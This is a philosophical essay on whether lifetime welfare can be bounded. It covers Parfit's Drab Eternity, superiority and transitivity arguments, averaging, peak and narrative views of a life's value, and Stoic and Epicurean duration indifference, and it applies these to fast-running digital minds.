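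The review also mentions, in support of Kraut's position, that an oyster has almost no psychological unity over time, so there is hardly a self for whom a long life could be good. One oyster that lives indefinitely is no better off than a long series of oysters that live for a few days each. This is a good reply to McTaggart, but it doesn't apply to the Drab Eternity, in which Parfit would presumably keep his memories and plans. Among digital minds, it applies to a program that feels a faint pleasure and remembers nothing, but not to a dull program that remembers its past.

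### From ecstasy to muzak in small steps

A life of 200 years at level 9 looks better than one of 100 years at level 10, and 400 years at level 8.1 looks better still. Suppose we keep cutting the level by a tenth and doubling the length. After 66 steps, the life is slightly below level 0.01 and lasts about 7 billion trillion years. If each life is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then this last life is better than the original 100 years at level 10.

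Rachels and Larry Temkin developed arguments of this kind. Temkin's best-known version uses pain. Two years of torture seem less bad than a slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long, which seems less bad than a still milder and longer one. The series ends with one extra mosquito bite a month over a very long life. But hardly anyone thinks the mosquito bites are worse than the torture.

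For pleasures, the argument shows that three plausible claims cannot all be true:

- **Trade-off**: enough extra time can always make up for a small loss of quality.
- **Superiority**: the Century of Ecstasy is better than any length of muzak and potatoes.
- **Transitivity**: if one life is better than another, and that life is better than a third, then the one we started with is better than the third.

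McTaggart accepts Trade-off and Transitivity and rejects Superiority. Griffin and Kraut accept Superiority, so if they also accept Transitivity, they have to reject Trade-off at some step in the series. Rachels and Temkin find Trade-off and Superiority so convincing that they reject Transitivity.

Rejecting Transitivity seems less strange if, as Temkin thinks, different factors can matter in different comparisons. When two lives are almost equally good at each moment, length may decide which is better, but when one is ecstatic and the other is drab, length may hardly matter. But then every life in the series is worse than some other life in it. We also couldn't represent lifetime welfare with numbers, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. So there would be no total for a ceiling to limit or for a fast digital mind to accumulate.

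Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain in *Millian Superiorities* (2005) why anyone who rejects Trade-off has to say where it fails. Suppose that no level in the series is superior to the next one down. Then some length of life at level 9 is at least as good as the century at level 10, some length at level 8.1 is at least as good as that, and so on down to 0.01. So if no length of life at 0.01 is at least as good as the century at level 10, there must be a step at which some amount of time at one level is better than *any* amount at a level only 10% lower.

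This sounds like a cliff, but they show that it can be a small drop. Suppose that n years at level x are worth

100x × n ÷ (n + 100)

so that a life at each level has its own limit of 100x. The Century of Ecstasy is then worth 500 units, and no length of life at 0.01 is worth more than 1. The early steps are still improvements, since 200 years at level 9 are worth 600 and 400 years at 8.1 are worth 648. But no length of life at level 5.9 could be worth more than 590. Somewhere between 8.1 and 5.9, extra time stops making up for the lost quality, though a very long life at 5.9 is not dramatically worse than 400 years at 8.1.

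Parfit later suggested another way to soften the break, in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016). Some lives in the series may be only imprecisely comparable, so that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Some of the steps are then not improvements, but there need not be an exact level at which extra time stops being enough.

A reader of the blog post suggests a more concrete place for the break: the point between Haydn and the oyster where a mind loses its self-awareness. People who value self-awareness may refuse that step however much extra life it brings. This reply works for the oyster, but not for a series in which the person always keeps her self-awareness and only the intensity of her pleasures changes.

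### Reaching the same conclusion without a long series

The blog post also adapts an argument that Michael Huemer gave in defence of the Repugnant Conclusion. We can state it with three lives:

| Life | Length and level | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 100 years at 9 | 900 | 9 |
| Extended | 100 years at 10, then 1,000,000 years at 0.001 | 2,000 | about 0.002 |
| Drab | 1,000,100 years at 0.01 | 10,001 | 0.01 |

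The extended life seems better than the excellent one, because it makes every year of the excellent life better and adds only good years. The drab life has higher total and average welfare than the extended one, and its welfare is spread more evenly. If it is therefore better than the extended life, and "better than" is transitive, the drab life is also better than the excellent one.

The reader who raised self-awareness replies that we should give up whichever claim is least plausible. He is about 80% confident that a life with a higher average, a higher total and a more even spread is better, but more than 90% confident that it is better to be Haydn than the oyster. It seems reasonable to doubt the first claim. The extended life contains a century at the ceiling, while the drab life contains only muzak and potatoes. Evenness is also less appealing within a life than between people. If one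 person has everything and another almost nothing, that may be unfair to the second person, but a wonderful century followed by dull ones in a single life is unfair to nobody.

Nebel gives a related argument in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, using chances instead of years. Suppose someone has a small chance of an excellent life, and will otherwise never exist. We could make the excellent life slightly better, and give her a life barely worth living in the cases where she would otherwise not exist. That seems better for her. We could then replace this gamble with the certainty of a life at a low level, but with a higher expected value. By repeating such changes, we can conclude that a guaranteed life barely worth living is better for her than a small chance of an excellent one.

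Nebel's version avoids the objection that a long dull ending spoils a good life, because the excellent life and the dull one happen in different possible futures. But it faces the objection that existing is never better for a person than not existing, since if the person had never existed, there would have been nobody to be worse off. McTaggart's version avoids this second objection, because the oyster exists either way and only the length of its life changes.

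### Can we trust our judgement about such long lives?

People who think a long enough oyster life would be better than a short excellent one often say that we can't imagine how long the oyster's life is. The blog post quotes a joke that Huemer tells, in which an astronomer says the sun will burn out in five billion years. A man in the audience panics, then is relieved when the astronomer repeats the figure, because he thought he had heard five *million*. Both numbers feel the same to us, so a billion years of mild pleasure doesn't feel a thousand times better than a million years of it. We also misjudge how small amounts build up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, if we could fold it in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick.

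Huemer also thinks we are bad at recognising lives that are only just good. When we imagine endless muzak, we probably imagine being bored by it, and so judge a bad life instead of a slightly good one. At level 0.01, even a tiny mistake about where zero lies could make us judge a good eternity to be bad.

These are good reasons to be less confident that Haydn's life is better, but they also weaken the step-by-step argument. Near the end of the series, we compare lives that last for billions of trillions of years. If our judgement about the Drab Eternity is unreliable because we can't imagine how long it lasts, so is our judgement that one of these lives is better than another. Defenders of Trade-off can reply that they rely on a general principle, which they support with more familiar cases, such as 200 years at level 9 against 100 at level 10. But Griffin and Kraut can accept those cases,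 because they only deny that the pattern holds at every level.

Another reply in the reader's comments does not depend on imagining a long time. Suppose you could enter a time loop, live the same very good day a thousand times, and then die. The reader accepts that a thousand such days might be a thousand times as *good* as one, but doubts that you have a thousand times as much *reason* to enter the loop. You might reasonably prefer to achieve something instead. If so, you could choose to be Haydn while admitting that the oyster ends up with more welfare. This would make the choice easier to defend, but the oyster's lifetime welfare would still be as large as McTaggart thought.

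### Long dull lives and long excellent ones

If superiority holds, it limits how good a digital mind's life can be when its experiences are always faint or simple. If the goods available at level 7 are superior to anything available at level 1, a human who spends 80 years at level 7 may have a better life than a digital mind that spends 80,000 subjective years at level 1. Running the digital mind faster or for longer won't change that.

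A momentary ceiling near the best human experiences also prevents the same argument from being used against humans. Parfit thought the life of a utility monster would have to be as far above ours as ours is above an oyster's. If digital minds could have goods that far above ours, which the ceiling rules out, perhaps no length of human life would be as good as a short life of theirs.

But superiority does not limit a digital mind that has the higher goods itself. A mind that spends 80,000 subjective years at level 7 has the same quality of life as the human for a thousand times as long, so it doesn't trade quality for time. If fifty years are enough of the higher goods, as in Griffin's example, a mind with a speed factor of 1,000 has enough after 18 calendar days. The rest of its life adds more of the same goods, which on Kraut's view don't lose value over time. He thinks Plato was right that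 we should want to possess the good eternally.

Under the formula that gave each level its own limit, no life at level 10 could be worth more than 1,000 units, however long it lasted. But we don't need that limit to explain why Haydn's life is better than the oyster's. We need only assume that years at 0.01 add up to very little. Haydn's life would still be better if every year at level 10 added a full 10 units for ever.

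## Can an average, a peak or the shape of a life replace the sum?

Even if some goods are superior to others, a mind that keeps enjoying the superior ones can accumulate them without limit. To limit lifetime welfare for every mind, we may have to stop adding up momentary welfare. We could instead judge a life by its average welfare, its peak welfare, or its shape, meaning the order of its good and bad periods.

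### The average level

On the averaging view, lifetime welfare is the sum of momentary welfare divided by the length of the life. An average can't exceed its highest value, so if momentary welfare can't exceed 10, lifetime welfare can't either. Running a mind at a different constant speed doesn't change its average. A digital mind that stays at level 7 has a lifetime welfare of 7 whether it runs for a second or for 80,000 years, as does a human who stays at that level.

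A drawback of averaging is that more good years can make a life worse. Suppose a woman has lived for 80 years at level 7 and could live another 1,000 at level 6, nearly as happy as before. Her sum would rise from 560 to 6,560, but her average would fall to about 6.1, so on the averaging view she would do better to die at 80. The view also implies that a baby who lives for one day at level 8 has a better life than she does. Similarly, if a prisoner is tortured for a year at level −10, a second year of torture at −9 would raise his average to −9.5 and so, on this view, improve his life.

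We also have to decide whether to average over clock time or subjective time. If a digital mind spends half a calendar year at human speed and welfare level 9, then half a year at 1,000 times human speed and level 3, its average is 6 in clock time but just over 3 in subjective time, because the second half lasts 500 subjective years.

Averages also behave differently from sums when we combine welfare across people. Thomas Hurka points out in *Average Utilitarianisms* (1982) that classical utilitarians get the same total whether they first add up each person's happiness over time or first add up everyone's happiness at each time. With averages, the order can matter. Suppose a human lives for 80 years at level 7, and a digital mind that runs no faster than a brain starts at the same time and lives for 80,000 years at level 1. If we average each life over time and then average the two lives,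 we get 4. If we average everyone alive in each year and then average the years, we get about 1.003, because the human is alive for only a thousandth of the time. To say how good each life is, we have to average within lives first, but that doesn't tell us how to evaluate a whole world.

In his work on perfectionism, Hurka defends a position between summing and averaging, on which extra amounts of a good have diminishing value. He rejects the sum because it lets enough low-grade activity outweigh real excellence, which he finds even more repellent than the corresponding result about pleasure.

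An intermediate view might reuse the formula that gave each level its own limit, 100x × n ÷ (n + 100), with x as the average level of a life that lasts n years. When n is small, the result is close to the sum, x × n. When n is very large, it is close to 100x, so only the average matters. The woman's 80 years at level 7 are worth 311, and the extra 1,000 years at level 6 raise her lifetime welfare to 556. The formula gives the right answer in her case and still sets a limit.

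But in longer lives, adding good years can again lower the total. A digital mind that lives for 80,000 years at level 7 has a life worth 699, and another 80,000 years at level 6 would reduce that to 650. The formula works for humans because their lives are short enough for it to behave like a sum, but it fails for digital minds because it behaves like an average over such long lives. More good years always increase the levelled-off sum, but it ranks long drab lives just as the plain sum does.

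### Rip's long sleep

Averages also depend on which times we count. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, imagines Rip, who is extremely well off as a child and as an adult but spends a very long time unconscious in between. If we count his welfare as zero while he is unconscious, a long enough sleep brings his average as close to zero as we like. With 60 waking years at level 9 and 1,000 years asleep, his average is about 0.5. Bramble finds this hard to accept and thinks most of us would say that Rip's average level was very high.

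Bramble concludes that Rip has no level of welfare while he sleeps, rather than a level of zero. He compares this to turning a radio's volume all the way down, which leaves no sound, not a sound with zero volume. He is arguing against Ben Bradley's view that the dead have a welfare level of zero, and he isn't defending averages as a measure of how good a life is. But someone who does defend them can use the idea. If we leave out the times when a digital mind is switched off, storing it for a million years doesn't change its average welfare.

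This solution makes the average very sensitive to tiny pleasures. Suppose that Rip has a faint, pleasant dream throughout his sleep, at level 0.001. Those 1,000 years now count because he has a level of welfare throughout them, and his average drops from 9 to about 0.5. It is hard to believe that a pleasant dream could make his life so much worse when a blank sleep of the same length would make it no worse at all. On the additive view, the dream adds one unit of welfare and the blank sleep adds none.

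### The best moment

Another way to bound lifetime welfare is to judge a life by its peak. Nietzsche suggested in 1879 that the quality of a life is the highest level it reaches. If momentary welfare has a ceiling, no life can then be worth more than that ceiling, and speed and length matter only by giving a mind more chances to reach a new high.

On this view, someone who spends one hour at level 10 and the rest of her life in misery has a better life than someone who spends 80 years at level 9. What happens after the best moment affects a life's value only if it is even better. A mind that has reached the ceiling can't have a better moment, so its owner could delete it, or torture it for 80,000 years, without making its life any worse.

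We could avoid some of this by counting the best fifty years instead of the best moment. One good hour would no longer be enough to reach the maximum lifetime welfare, which would be 500. But a digital mind with a speed factor of 1,000 lives through fifty subjective years in about 18 days. If it spent them at the ceiling, nothing that happened to it after that would change its lifetime welfare.

### Judgements that ignore duration

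Few philosophers defend a peak view, but people's judgements about their own past experiences often fit something like it. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 students complete two trials with a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one. When they could choose which trial to repeat, 22 chose the long one.

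The long trial contained all the pain of the short one, plus more. Kahneman and colleagues explained the choice by saying that people remember an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to its length. They called this duration neglect.

Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi looked for the same pattern in judgements about whole lives, in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001). Their participants read about a fictional woman called Jen, who was very happy and died suddenly and painlessly in a car accident. She lived to 30 in some versions and to 60 in others, and some versions added five years that were pleasant but less happy than the rest. Participants rated how desirable Jen's life was as a whole and how much total happiness it contained.

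Doubling the length of Jen's life made no real difference to either rating, and adding five mildly pleasant years lowered both. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. People rated terrible lives more highly when they ended with extra years that were bad but less bad than before. An averaging view would give the same verdicts. If Jen's first 30 years were at level 9 and the last five at level 6, her average would fall from 9 to about 8.6.

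These results show how people judge lives and episodes, but they don't show that the averaging view is true, because that view is about what is good for someone. The students in the cold-water experiment had to rely on memory and probably made a mistake. If they had been told that they were choosing the same pain plus 30 seconds of extra pain, it is hard to see what reason they could have given for their choice.

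Jen's case is less clear, because participants could see from the description how long she lived. But one question was about her total happiness, and 60 very happy years surely contain more happiness than 30. Since participants gave about the same answer for both, they don't seem to have been working out a total. They may have been reporting the same overall impression when they rated how desirable Jen's life was. Someone can still believe, after reflection, that the extra years made Jen's life worse, but they need an argument that doesn't depend on how people answer when they aren't thinking about duration.

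The evidence is more useful as a warning about philosophers' examples. If people give too much weight to endings when they judge 90 seconds of cold water, they may do the same when they judge lives that end well or badly.

### Two lives with the same sum

The best-known examples of this kind come from *Well-Being and Time*, in which Velleman compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then improves to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through midlife disasters to a miserable old age. We can suppose that every moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so the sums are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still say that the improving life is better.

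An additive theorist might reply that when we prefer a life that improves, we aren't really imagining equal sums. Perhaps we assume that a successful adult's joys are greater than a child's. Velleman doubts this, because we would explain our preference by saying that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse, not that the best retirement is better than the best childhood. His argument requires only that the preference be reasonable, even if not everyone shares it, since the additive view implies that two lives with equal sums are equally good.

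Velleman's other argument is that nobody treats a happy childhood as money in the bank. If lifetime welfare were a sum, fifteen good years at the start would permanently raise the lowest total a person could end up with. But when we read about a happy childhood in a biography, we don't think it limits how badly the life could turn out. This argument is weaker for digital minds. Early good years raise a human's lowest possible total because she has a limited number of years left in which to lose what she gained. A mind that can last indefinitely could lose any early gain, even if lifetime welfare is a sum.

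Velleman compares two lives in which you are equally well off at every moment, so any upward slope is the same in both. In the first, your first ten years of marriage are unhappy and end in divorce, after which you marry someone else and are happy. In the second, the marriage is just as unhappy for ten years, but then the relationship matures and you are happy with the same person. You regard the ten bad years as a dead loss in the first life and as the foundation of your happiness in the second. Velleman thinks the second life may be better because its later years redeem the earlier ones.

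Velleman concludes that the second life is better because of its story of effort and reward, rather than because it fulfils your early desire to make the marriage work. He supposes that you also had an equally strong desire to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each life then fulfils one of your early desires and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the life in which your efforts pay off.

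This example is harder to explain by a bias towards good endings, since both lives end equally well. It supports a narrative view, on which an event's contribution to a life depends partly on its place in the story. An election victory can mean the end of years of frustration or a brief success before a decline, even if the politician is equally happy on the night in either case.

Velleman also offers an explanation of why momentary welfare doesn't add up. When we judge someone's financial welfare, we ignore her health and her marriage, though both may affect how much good her money does her. So we can't work out her overall welfare by adding her financial welfare to her physical and emotional welfare. Similarly, when we judge how well off someone is at a moment, we ignore how that moment interacts with the rest of her life. On Velleman's view, lifetime welfare is therefore a separate dimension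 of welfare, and we can't calculate it from momentary welfare, even if we know the order of the moments.

### Does later success count for more?

Michael Slote's examples, which Velleman builds on, are about timing. One politician spends years in obscurity, reaches high office late in life and dies in power. Another reaches the same office young, does as much good, then loses power and never gets it back. Slote thinks the first man is more fortunate, and suggests that we prefer goods that come late.

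Velleman agrees about the politicians, but for a different reason. Suppose someone who doesn't know how old he is could have ten years of political success in either his thirties or his fifties, and knows nothing else about the two lives. Velleman suspects that he wouldn't care which until he learned that the late success would come at the end of a long climb and the early one would come before a decline.

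If Slote were right that later goods count for more, long lives would gain. Suppose the weight of a year rises steadily from 1 to 2 over the first century and then stays at 2. A digital mind that lived for 80,000 subjective years would have almost twice the welfare that the plain sum gives it.

Slote's preference for the prime of life could set a limit, though. *A new well-being atomism* (Hersch and Weltman, 2022) quotes him as saying that goods outside the prime count "negligibly or not at all". Suppose the prime lasts 40 years and counts in full. A human who stays at level 7 gets 280 units from it. A digital mind that lives 80,000 subjective years at the same level, also with a 40-year prime, gets 280 too if its other years count for nothing. But if those years count for a hundredth of their usual value, they add about 5,600 units. The same change would hardly affect a human's total, but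 it multiplies the digital mind's by 21.

It is also unclear why a digital mind's prime should last 40 years. Humans pass their prime because they age and retire, but a mind that doesn't age might stay in its prime for as long as it runs.

### Dorsey's explanation of shape

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, compares several explanations of why an upward slope seems good. He contrasts O. J. Simpson, who went from football fame to a murder trial and later to prison, with an invented mirror image, J. O. Nospmis, who goes to prison young and becomes a celebrated basketball coach. Nospmis's life seems good in a way that Simpson's doesn't. Two possible explanations are that decline causes further unhappiness and that people want their lives to improve. Dorsey thinks the difference would remain even if Simpson never dwelt on his past and neither man had any desire about the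 shape of his life.

Dorsey also rejects the idea that later goods are better just because they come later, and that improvement is good in itself. If either were true, it should apply to short periods too. Suppose you have a wonderful Friday evening with friends, drink too much, feel terrible on Saturday and only a little better on Sunday. In another version, you are ill on Friday after drinking on Thursday, recover slowly and have the wonderful evening on Sunday. The second weekend improves as it goes on, but Dorsey doesn't think it is better than the first.

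Another of Dorsey's cases is close to a possible digital life. Two people spend their whole lives connected to machines that stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains, and have no other goods. One machine starts at neutral and increases the pleasure twice a year, while the other starts high and reduces it at the same rate. The total pleasure is the same. Dorsey finds it implausible that the order could matter. If he is right, the shape of a life can't make it better or worse for a digital mind that feels only simple pleasure.

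Dorsey concludes that a life's shape matters only as a sign of something else, a position he calls the relational view. An upward slope often shows that the events of a life form a successful long-term project, but a life with a downward slope can be just as good. The football running back John Riggins had his greatest success at about 33, while the baseball manager Jack McKeon had his in his seventies. Both had excellent careers, and Dorsey sees no reason to prefer McKeon's life just because baseball managers peak later than running backs.

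### Can the moments carry the story?

Velleman argues that the additive view is false because the story of a life matters to how good the life is. Dorsey disagrees, because the story might affect how good each moment is, and we could then still add up the moments. Suppose someone wanders into a ceremony and is accidentally given the Heisman Trophy, college football's highest award. That moment would be less good for her than for a player who had worked towards it for years, so Dorsey concludes that a moment's welfare can depend on how it relates to other events.

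In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, Brown argues that letting stories affect the value of moments doesn't save the additive view. Stories might also add value directly to the life as a whole, which an additive theorist has to deny. The theorist also has to accept that later events can change how well off someone was earlier. Brown imagines an athlete who wins a trophy and then, at a party a year later, behaves so insufferably that he loses all his friends. It seems implausible that the party made him worse off when he received the trophy than he appeared to be at the time.

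Brown's other objection is about Velleman's two lives, which are supposed to have equal sums. If the sums already include the value of the story, an additive theorist has to say the lives are equally good, which is what the example was meant to disprove. If they leave it out, the improving life has a higher sum once we include it, so it is no puzzle that this life is better. Either way, the additive theorist explains away the intuition about shape instead of accounting for it. Brown allows that the two views are logically compatible, but thinks we have good reason not to combine them.

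Hersch and Weltman try to keep the additive view without letting later events change how good earlier moments were. They divide momentary welfare into three parts. The first is whatever is good or bad about the moment by itself, such as pleasure. The second depends on what has already happened, so winning a Nobel Prize is better for someone who has done decades of work, whether or not she thinks about that work. The third depends on what the person expects, or could reasonably expect, to happen. Lifetime welfare is the sum of all three parts over every moment.

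On this account, reversing the order of someone's good and bad years changes the sum. Success after a hard childhood is worth more than the same success after an easy one, so a life that improves has a larger sum. This avoids Brown's objection about the trophy, since a disaster next year doesn't affect how well off the athlete is tonight unless he could have expected it. But it also means that Velleman's two lives, which he describes as having equal sums, may be impossible, and this won't satisfy someone who finds them easy to imagine.

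The difference could be large for a digital mind that works on one project for 10,000 years. Antti Kauppinen thinks an athlete's painful training is good for her if it leads to victory and bad for her if it doesn't. If so, the result on the last day could change the value of all 10,000 years. Hersch and Weltman reply that we don't blame an investment banker for a sensible investment that fails through bad luck. On their view, the mind's work was good for it as long as it could reasonably expect to succeed, and failure affects only the moments afterwards.

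Their account also makes it matter which parts of momentary welfare the ceiling covers. If the ceiling of 10 applies to all three parts together, a life can still be worth at most M × s × T. If it applies only to pleasure and other goods of the moment, looking back on a long and successful past could raise a mind's momentary welfare above 10. An older mind would have more to look back on, so its momentary welfare might keep rising, and its lifetime total would then grow faster than its age.

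Hersch and Weltman argue that additive views needn't imply that longer lives are better. In response to the familiar problem of the long drab life, which Owen King had raised, they suggest making excellent moments count for so much more that the drab life never catches up. But if we count an excellent year as 10,000 units instead of 10, a century of them comes to a million, and a life at level 0.01 still overtakes it after 100 million years. A higher number only delays the result. Their better answer is that, on some theories, a drab life might contain nothing of value to add up. This stops the drab life from overtaking the excellent one, but it doesn't limit how much an excellent life can be worth if it continues.

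### Minds that have no story

Velleman thinks that some animals have momentary welfare but no lifetime welfare. He assumes that a cow, like Kraut's oyster, has no idea of its own future, so it can't care about having one series of good moments instead of another. He also assumes that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that can't care about it. A cow can therefore be well or badly off at a moment, but no sequence of moments is better for it than any other, and its life as a whole has no value for it, not even a value of zero.

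If Velleman is right, a digital mind with no idea of its own future couldn't have enormous lifetime welfare, because it wouldn't have lifetime welfare at all. But its suffering wouldn't add up over time either, and nor would a cow's. Ten hours of agony would in no sense be worse for a cow than one hour, which is very hard to believe. Most people who want to shorten an animal's suffering think they are doing it for the animal's sake.

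In a footnote, Velleman makes an exception for someone who spends her whole life semiconscious and inactive. Such a life would have almost no narrative structure, and he allows that its value would be the sum of its good and bad moments. This is hard to reconcile with what he says about cows, unless a semiconscious person can care about her life as a whole. If the exception holds, a digital mind that spent 80,000 years in a pleasant daze would gain no extra welfare from its life story, but its lifetime welfare would accumulate without limit.

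### A bonus for shape, or nothing but shape

Whether the shape of a life can limit its value depends on whether we add shape to the sum or replace the sum with it. As a simple measure of shape, let the *rise* of a life be its average level in the second half minus its average level in the first half. The table shows the rise of four lives, with time measured in subjective years. The last column is the sum plus ten times the rise.

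| Life | Sum | Average | Peak | Rise | Sum plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 80 years | 400 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 450 |
| Falls steadily from 10 to 0 over 80 years | 400 | 5 | 10 | −5 | 350 |
| Climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 80,000 years | 400,000 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 400,050 |
| Climbs from 0 to 10 over 80 years, then stays at 10 for 79,920 years | 799,600 | 9.995 | 10 | 0.01 | 799,600.1 |

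The bonus does what Velleman's example seems to require, because it ranks the first life above the second. But it makes almost no difference to the long lives, whose totals can still grow without limit. A larger bonus wouldn't change this. Even if we halved the value of every declining life, one that lasted long enough would still exceed any finite value. A penalty could cancel the growth of the sum only if it kept increasing with the length of the life, which would make it a penalty for length.

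Velleman would reject any formula of this kind. He thinks some turns of plot may be so bad that no amount of momentary welfare could make up for them. If so, a digital mind whose life ended in disgrace might have a worse life than a modestly successful human, even after 80,000 happy years. This limits only the value of lives that go wrong. On Dorsey's view, successful projects are what matter, and a mind that lived for 80,000 years could have a thousand careers as good as McKeon's. If each one adds something, the total has no limit. To set a limit, we would have to treat the whole life as a single story and claim that a story can't be better than a certain amount, whether or not it also needs an end.

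The other option is to count only shape. The first and third lives in the table are then equally good, because both climb from 0 to 10 and have a rise of 5. This view is bounded, but it ignores how well off people are. A life that climbs from −10 to 0 also has a rise of 5, though no moment of it is good. And adding 79,920 years at the ceiling to the first life would reduce its rise from 5 to 0.01, which would remove almost all of its value.

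We could fix the first of these problems by combining the rise with the average, so that a life's level and direction both matter. Lifetime welfare would still have a limit, because neither number can grow with the length of the life. But for the same reason, stretching a life would never change its value. Suppose a human suffers at level −10 for 40 years and then lives at level 10 for 40 more. A digital mind goes through the same two stages, but each lasts 40,000 subjective years. On any view based only on levels and proportions, the two lives are equally good, even though the digital mind suffers 1,000 times as long.

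## Is a longer happy life happier?

The Stoics, Epicurus and Plotinus all thought that someone who is happy for a day is just as happy as someone who is happy for a century. They accepted duration indifference, the view that a happy life is no better for lasting longer. If this view is true, speed and lifespan drop out of the formula M × s × T, and a digital mind that is already completely happy gains nothing for itself by running faster or for longer.

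These writers discussed *eudaimonia*, which translators render as "happiness" or "well-being". It means living well rather than feeling cheerful. The word can describe someone's condition today or her life as a whole, and an argument about the first may not hold for the second.

### The Stoics on good timing

The Stoics held that virtue is the only good and that a happy life is a virtuous one, lived in harmony with nature. In Cicero's dialogue *De Finibus* (Loeb edition, 1931), the Roman politician Cato explains why they thought length adds nothing to such a life. He argues that acting well means doing the right thing at the right moment, and an action doesn't become more timely by lasting longer. He compares happiness to a shoe. If all we want from a shoe is that it fits, many shoes are no better than a few, and big shoes are no better than small ones. In the same way, he concludes, lasting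 happiness is no more desirable than brief happiness.

Cato also answers the objection that wisdom, like good health, should be worth more when it lasts. He replies that we measure the value of health by its duration, but the value of virtue by its timeliness. If lasting longer made every good thing better, an easy childbirth would be better if it were drawn out.

That shows only that length doesn't improve everything. An easy childbirth is good mainly because it is less bad than a hard one, so we want it to be short. The shoe is a better comparison, but Cato varies only the number and size of the shoes, not how long they last. A shoe that fits for ten years fits no better than one that falls apart after an hour, but it is the better shoe to own.

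The Stoic writer Seneca gives a more general argument in *On Various Aspects of Virtue*, the sixty-sixth of his letters to his friend Lucilius. He says that nothing perfect can increase, because if we can add something to a thing, it wasn't yet perfect. In the same way, nothing can be straighter than what is already straight. Seneca mostly uses this to argue that virtue is equally good in comfort and under torture, but the same reasoning would seem to apply to a long life and a short one.

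But his example suggests a reply. A straight line two metres long is no straighter than one a metre long, but it is longer, so something can be perfect in one respect and still leave room for more in another. Seneca similarly says that a person who dies in infancy and one who dies in old age are equally dead, although one lived longer. We need some reason other than their being equally dead to conclude that their lives were equally good.

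### Wisdom that lasts a moment

Plutarch, in *De Stoicorum repugnantiis*, his work on the Stoics' contradictions, quotes Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, as saying that people are no happier for being happy longer, and that eternal happiness is no more worth choosing than happiness that lasts a moment. But Chrysippus seems to have had doubts about very short happiness, because in the same passage he says that if someone could be wise only for the last minute of his life, it wouldn't be worth stretching out a finger to get such wisdom.

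Plutarch thinks these claims contradict each other. The view would merely be strange if wisdom were only a means to happiness, but the Stoics hold that wisdom is happiness. Their claims therefore imply that a moment of happiness is worth as much as an eternity of it and also worth nothing, which would make eternal happiness worth nothing too.

A Stoic might answer that nobody can be wise for just a moment. Cato says that virtue requires long practice and lifelong steadfastness, so a flash of insight before death wouldn't be wisdom. That would explain why the flash is worthless, but it also means that happiness requires a minimum length of time, so length isn't entirely irrelevant.

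Alternatively, the momentary sage may really be wise but have no time to use her wisdom. This is a natural way to read Chrysippus's remark, but it threatens his view. If wisdom is worth more when we have an hour to use it than a second, he has to explain why a year isn't better than an hour. He can't answer that the wisdom was already complete by the end of the hour, because it was complete in the first second.

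The satirist Lucian mocked the other option in a dialogue quoted in the online discussion of *Episode 216* of Lucretius Today, a podcast about Epicurean philosophy. In it, a student called Hermotimus expects to need about twenty more years of hard study to reach happiness. His friend asks whether one day of happiness would be enough to justify the effort, and Hermotimus says he would be content with the briefest moment. He is more consistent than Chrysippus, because on duration indifference, more time spent happy could not make the study more worthwhile.

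### Epicurus and quenched thirst

Duration indifference is more surprising in Epicurus, who thought that pleasure is the highest good. According to the nineteenth of his Principal Doctrines, a list of short statements of his philosophy, infinite time and finite time contain equal pleasure if we measure the limits of pleasure by reason. According to the twentieth, the body wants unlimited pleasure and would need infinite time to get it, but a mind that understands the body's limits already has a complete life and doesn't need infinite time. Epicurus adds that when such a mind dies, it doesn't think it has fallen short of the best life.

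Rosenbaum (1990), in *Epicurus on Pleasure and the Complete Life*, defends these doctrines by explaining what Epicurus meant by pleasure. Drinking when you are thirsty is an active, or "kinetic", pleasure, and no longer being thirsty is a static one. Epicurus thought the best condition is a static one, in which the body is free from pain and the mind from disturbance. He held that once all pain has gone, pleasure can vary but can't increase.

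Rosenbaum compares this condition to complete health. Either you are completely healthy or you aren't, and staying completely healthy for another year doesn't make you healthier. He concedes that the argument wouldn't work for kinetic pleasures, because their intensity seems able to rise indefinitely, so someone who wanted them would have reason to keep living in search of more intense ones.

If kinetic pleasure has a ceiling, that reason also no longer applies to a digital mind that has reached it, because the mind couldn't hope for a higher level of pleasure. But it could still hope for more time at the same level, and Rosenbaum needs to show that this extra time isn't worth having either.

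Rosenbaum thinks the nineteenth doctrine is about how long we need in order to have the greatest good, not how much pleasure a life contains. On his reading, we need no longer than the time in which we have it. This makes the doctrine much easier to believe. But he also says that the life of a happy eighty-year-old is no more valuable than that of a happy sixty-year-old, which doesn't follow. We might need only a moment to have the greatest good and still be better off having it for longer.

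### Can a hedonist say this?

In the second book of *De Finibus*, Cicero objects that Epicurus, as a hedonist, can't consistently say that duration makes no difference to happiness, though someone who thinks virtue is the only good can. Long pains are worse than short ones, so by the same reasoning long pleasures should be better. Cicero adds that Epicurus calls the gods both happy and eternal. If duration made no difference, the immortal Jupiter would be no happier than Epicurus.

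Rosenbaum replies that pain can increase with time, although static pleasure doesn't. Thirst, for example, gets worse the longer we go without water, but once we have drunk enough, the absence of thirst doesn't grow in the same way.

In this example, thirst is more intense on the second day than on the first, which would make it worse even if duration didn't matter. To test Cicero's claim, we need a pain whose intensity stays the same, such as a steady headache. Two days of it seem worse than one, although it hurts no more on the second day. If so, duration alone can make pain worse, and Cicero can again ask why it doesn't also make freedom from pain better.

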